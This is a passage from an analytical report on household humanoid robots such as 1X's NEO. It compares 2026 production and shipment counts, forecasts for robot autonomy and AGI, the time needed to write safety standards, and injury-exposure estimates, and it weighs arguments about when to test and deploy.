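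1X's NEO is closer to the robot in the kitchen example. In April, 1X (2026) announced that its Californian factory had started full-scale production, with capacity for 10,000 robots a year and a plan to reach more than 100,000 by the end of 2027. It also said it had sold its entire first year's production in five days, but SMARTmania, a Czech technology site, points out that these were reservations with a refundable $200 deposit. Deposits on 10,000 robots come to $2 million, compared with $200 million at full price, so buyers have committed very little money so far.

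1X promises on its order page to make the first home deliveries in 2026. SMARTmania reported in November that 1X employees had received robots from the first weeks of production to try at home. Some American customers could expect theirs before the end of the year, according to the report, while buyers elsewhere would have to wait until 2027 or later.

1X's NEO will do only basic chores by itself for its first owners, and the company has blocked cooking completely. In an early press trial, with a person steering it throughout, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it almost fell while closing a dishwasher. The trial therefore showed the limits of the robot's body and remote control, not of the software that controls it when it works by itself.

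1X has since introduced a model that plans a task by generating a short video of it and converting the video into movements. The model takes 12 seconds to compute five seconds of movement, so a chore with four minutes of movement would require almost ten minutes of computation. A toddler running at 1.25 metres per second could cover 15 metres during one 12-second pause, so the robot also needs a faster system to handle collisions.

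### Made, shipped and working

China's industry ministry counted more than 40,000 humanoids produced in the first half of 2026 and expects over 100,000 for the year, Global Times reported. Market researchers count shipments, and their totals are much lower. IDC counted nearly 25,000 worldwide in the same six months, according to 聯合新聞網's *IDC上半年全球人形機器人出貨量近2.5萬台* (2026). *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) reports more than 22,000. Yu's figure is consistent with Counterpoint's count of more than 38,000 in the first nine months, including over 16,000 in the third quarter, reported in IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026).

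A third firm, Smart Analytics Global, credits the Chinese maker AgiBot with about 8,400 robots and 44% of the market, which implies a total of about 19,000.

| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's industry ministry | Humanoids produced in China | First half of 2026 | More than 40,000 |
| IDC | Humanoids shipped worldwide | First half of 2026 | Nearly 25,000 |
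| Counterpoint | Humanoids shipped worldwide | First half of 2026 | About 22,000 |
| Smart Analytics Global | Humanoids shipped worldwide | First half of 2026 | About 19,000 |

Some of the difference is probably robots that makers had built but not yet shipped. Definitions also differ, as HuffPost Greece's *Κίνα* notes. It cites an estimate by the research institute MERICS that China produced about 12,800 humanoids in 2025, while City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* puts Chinese shipments that year at about 18,000. China is unlikely to have shipped that many more humanoids than it made, so the two figures probably count different kinds of robot.

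The firms also disagree about China's share of global humanoid robot shipments. IDC puts it at 77.9% (TechNode, *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1*, 2026), while Smart Analytics Global puts Chinese makers' share above 97%. The difference may be because IDC counted robots delivered in China, while Smart Analytics Global counted robots from Chinese companies, wherever the buyers were.

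Far fewer humanoid robots do useful work than have been installed. Alex Zhou, founder of the robot-hand maker LinkerBot, estimates that about 20,000 were installed worldwide in 2025 but only a few thousand were really working, according to iDNES.cz's *Roboti už běhají, zvládnou i kung-fu. O budoucnosti ale rozhodnou jejich ruce*. Zhou sells better hands, so he has a reason to stress what current robots can't do, but other evidence also suggests that their practical use is limited. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* cites Counterpoint's finding that more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, data collection or research. *China's humanoid robots have captivated the world* (Liu and He, 2026) quotes a man who rents out humanoids for events and calls them "basically oversized toys".

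Even working robots may run for very few hours. City News Service describes about a dozen humanoids in a Chinese bearing factory that accumulated around 1,000 hours in a year and completed over 60,000 parts. At 35 to 40 seconds each, those parts would take roughly 600 hours, so the 1,000 hours must be the total for all the robots, which averages about 14 minutes a day per robot.

Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports that Agility Robotics has three robots at its best-documented customer, a US warehouse where its machines have moved more than 100,000 containers since 2024. Neither company has published how many hours this took. A tester can't estimate an injury rate from shipments or containers moved without knowing how long the robots ran and how close people were to them.

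### When could a robot run a household alone?

In 2025, Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, gave a median estimate of 2030 for robots that run households entirely autonomously (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*). He expects a "self-improvement flywheel", in which robots improve by learning from their own use. A Californian robotics executive cited by Hindustan Times estimates that 10,000 robots could gather training data much faster than YouTube gains new video.

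Alex Gajewski of the robotics laboratory Pantograph is even more optimistic. He argues that once a robot can reliably perform a series of dexterous actions, existing AI will be able to combine them into complex tasks. He expects that in less than two years, a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself. He and Levine both work for companies that would benefit if investors believed them, though they also know the technology well.

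Others expect a longer wait. In June 2026 Liu and He wrote that humanoids were still years away from replacing human labour in factories or households. They also cited a forecast by the bank Morgan Stanley that a billion humanoids will be in use by 2050, with adoption accelerating only after at least a decade. City News Service expects humanoids to need at least eight more years before they can do highly technical work in car factories, such as welding or assembling wiring.

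Levine and Morgan Stanley could both be right, because Levine estimated when robots could run a household and the bank estimated when people would use them in large numbers. Robots could have that ability in 2030 and still be too expensive or not trusted enough to be common in 2036. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, expects commercial services to adopt robots faster than households.

The main disagreement about capability is whether skills transfer to new places. Epoch AI, a research organisation, calls transfer the main bottleneck, because most demonstrations show robots that developers have trained further on specific tasks in specific settings. It also finds that reliability falls in varied environments such as homes. Jim Fan, NVIDIA's director of robotics, describes a "blind gymnast" problem, in which a robot may perform a practised routine perfectly until a kerb, a wall or a small child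 gets in the way.

Better demonstrations in familiar rooms therefore provide little evidence about Levine's forecast. It would be more informative to test one robot in 50 kitchens it has never seen, without extra training or a remote operator, and publish every attempt. A good result in 2027 or 2028 would make a date around 2030 much more plausible.

Hands are another obstacle. Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, says robotic hands can be extremely dexterous but are less sensitive than human ones. Sensitivity matters when a robot has to feel that a wet glass is slipping.

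Speed is less of an obstacle. Epoch AI estimates that robots are three to ten times slower than people, but notes that a slow robot can still be useful if it works while the owner is out. In an empty home, the robot can't hit anyone with its arm, but nobody is there to turn off a tap or put out a battery fire. Some tasks, such as helping people get dressed or take medicine, also have to be done while the person is home.

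### Forecasts for broader AI

Some forecasts concern AI that can do most of what people can, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Simula may have meant something like this, since general-purpose AI models already exist. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in spring 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Metaculus, a forecasting site, collects predictions from the public. OpenAI has set a target for an automated AI researcher. The table shows how much the dates and definitions differ.

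| Source | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A "weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The first general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | An AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (median) |

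The experts' median estimate of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which they gave an 80% chance. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't would push the median later. But the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

An AI could meet OpenAI's target without being able to do a lawyer's or an accountant's job, or the experts' definition without being able to pick up a cup. None of these dates is a forecast for a home robot. Results for GPT-6 Astra and other models controlling robot arms suggest that better reasoning would help robots, but it wouldn't improve their sense of touch.

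AI models need testing now, whenever AGI arrives, because some can already break into computer systems. In April 2026 the forecasting group AI Futures estimated that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. If that continues, a team that needs a year to build a test should include tasks six to eight times as long as the longest that models can manage when work begins. Otherwise, the test may be too easy by the time it is finished.

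### The lead-time argument

The argument for starting work on testing now depends on three premises. Assurance takes a long time to develop, it should be ready before robots are in wide use, and wide use may come sooner than the work would take. If wide use begins at time $T$ and the work takes a time $L$, the latest safe starting date is

$$t_{\text{start}} = T - L$$

Recent standards projects give a rough estimate of $L$. ISO planned 36 months for its standard on balancing industrial robots, and its revision of ISO 13482 has taken roughly five years. China's ministry has proposed 18 months for each of its mandatory standards. A maker then has to collect evidence, which would take another 330 days with the staged trial described for the dishwasher robot. The table assumes that work on a new standard for legged home robots begins in January 2027 and that the trial starts when the standard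 is ready.

| Time to write the standard | Standard ready | Trial complete |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | July 2028 | May 2029 |
| 36 months | January 2030 | November 2030 |
| Five years | January 2032 | November 2032 |

Levine's estimate implies about an even chance that robots could run a household before a maker finished its trial under the 36-month schedule. Someone who gives his view only a one in three chance of being right, and otherwise expects no such robot before 2036, would still put the chance at about 17% ($\frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{2}$). Preparation can be worthwhile at that probability, even if the robots will most likely arrive later.

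The premise about lead time is weaker than it appears from the table. A maker can drive a robot's arm into a force sensor, or test what happens when a child-sized dummy gets in the way, without waiting for a standards committee. Committees may also work faster if their members believe that products are close to release. A single careful maker could perhaps prepare a limited product in less than two years.

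However, buyers and regulators need shared methods to compare one maker's results with another's, and makers can't create these alone. Laboratories also have to buy equipment, train people and check that their results agree. The lead-time argument is therefore strongest for shared methods and test facilities. For physical hazards, the argument hardly depends on forecasts, because a robot already on sale may fall over or catch fire however little it can do by itself.

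### How many people would be exposed?

A fleet of 10,000 robots, each working an assumed two hours a day, runs for 7.3 million hours a year. At a rate of one serious injury per 100,000 hours, there would be about 73 serious injuries a year. If a maker delivered the robots evenly over its first year, only half would be in use on average, and there would be about 36 serious injuries that year.

The two hours of daily use is a guess. If owners used their robots as little as the bearing factory did, 10,000 of them would cause about eight serious injuries a year. But the maker would also collect evidence more slowly, taking more than four months instead of 15 days to record 300,000 hours.

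1X plans to have the capacity to make 100,000 robots a year by the end of 2027. If that many robots were in use, a tenfold increase, the number of injuries would rise from 73 to 730, assuming the same injury rate and two hours' use a day. To keep the total at 73, the company would have to make the robots ten times safer and, by the rule of three, record ten times as many injury-free hours to show it.

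The risk to each family doesn't depend on how many others own the robot. If a robot caused one serious injury per 100,000 hours of use and ran two hours a day, about one household in 137 would have a serious injury each year. A maker with only 100 customers would still have to justify that risk to them.

### Reasons to wait

An early standard may suit a design that few families choose. NEO has legs, while the company Reflex makes a two-metre humanoid with a wheeled base and pincers for hands, and nobody knows which type families will prefer. The performance standard for household robots on wheels or tracks already does not cover NEO. A standard with detailed requirements for knees and ankles could be equally useless if most families choose wheeled robots.

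Standards writers can reduce this problem by specifying how a robot must perform instead of which parts it must use. For example, the same test could apply to robots with legs or wheels: cut the robot's power beside a child-sized dummy and measure the force on the dummy. Detailed rules for one type of joint can wait until designs settle.

Another objection is that makers can learn about homes only by putting robots in them. 1X's plan is partly to ship robots and then improve them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*. City News Service's account of factory robots supports this approach, especially since family kitchens vary much more than production lines. Success rates above 95% were feasible in the laboratory, but developers had to keep refining the training data to stay above 98% on the production line because of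 oil on the floor, people walking past and changing light.

This is a good argument for small trials but not for large early sales. Suppose a maker needs 30 days to notice a dangerous fault, find its cause and stop the robots. At one serious injury per 100,000 hours, a fleet of 1,000 would cause an average of 0.6 injuries in that time, and a fleet of 10,000 would cause six. The larger fleet gathers data ten times faster, but the engineers' investigation doesn't necessarily speed up as much.

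Sceptics also point to missed dates. In June 2026, Liu and He wrote that Tesla planned to start producing its Optimus humanoid later that year, after repeated delays. By October, Tesla was aiming to deliver to customers in late 2027, according to Lambert's *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (2026). Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, cited problems with hands, durability and AI. The Chinese carmaker XPENG promised mass production of its IRON robot by the end of 2026, then moved it to 2027 nine days later, according to Tesla Mag's *XPENG repousse la production de masse de son robot IRON à 2027* (2026).

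Companies have good reasons to announce optimistic dates, so it makes sense to expect further delays. But forecasts can also be too low. IDC recently raised its forecast for humanoid shipments in 2030 by about 50%, to more than 750,000, and the average price of a Unitree humanoid fell 72% between 2023 and 2025. Unreliable forecasts are a reason to prepare for a wide range of dates. Only someone confident that useful home robots are more than a decade away could safely put off the work on autonomy, and the evidence doesn't justify that confidence.

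The most serious objection to delaying deployment is that some people badly need help at home. A robot that picks things up from the floor could save an older person from a dangerous fall. Suppose such robots prevented one serious injury per 50,000 hours of use and caused one per 100,000. A fleet of 10,000, each used two hours a day, would then prevent about 146 serious injuries a year and cause 73, so delaying it for a year would mean about 73 more injuries overall.

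Nobody has measured the benefit, and a robot may not prevent many falls if it needs two minutes and a remote operator to fold a shirt. It may also help one person and hurt another. An adult who lives alone can decide whether a robot's help is worth the risk, but a toddler can't. A maker could therefore start with adults who would benefit most and have no children at home. It would still need to test the robot with frail users, because a light bump could knock them over.

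Much of the testing needn't delay a launch. Engineers can measure impact forces while others train the policy, and they can improve a test method without taking robots away from people who already use them. Delay becomes hard to avoid when a test finds a serious fault, and developers then have to weigh the drawbacks of waiting against the harm the fault would do.

### What to do without knowing the date

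Robots already on sale need reliable force limits, safe batteries and a tested way to stop, whether autonomous home robots arrive in 2030 or 2045. Their makers should also record working hours, near misses and use of remote control from the start, because they can't reconstruct this information later.

Shared test methods that don't depend on a particular design are also worth developing now. If robots arrive late, laboratories will have had more time to compare results and correct mistakes. The case for better tests of AI models is simpler, because people already rely on these models and every month of delay affects them.

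The date matters more for detailed rules about a robot's decisions, such as how it should respond to a child who keeps running at it. If useful autonomy is three years away, regulators may have to adopt rough rules and soon replace them, but if it is 15 years away, they can first study how families and robots behave together. Regulators could avoid relying on either date by tying requirements to events. For example, they could require an independent test in unfamiliar homes before a maker lets its robot work around children without a remote operator.
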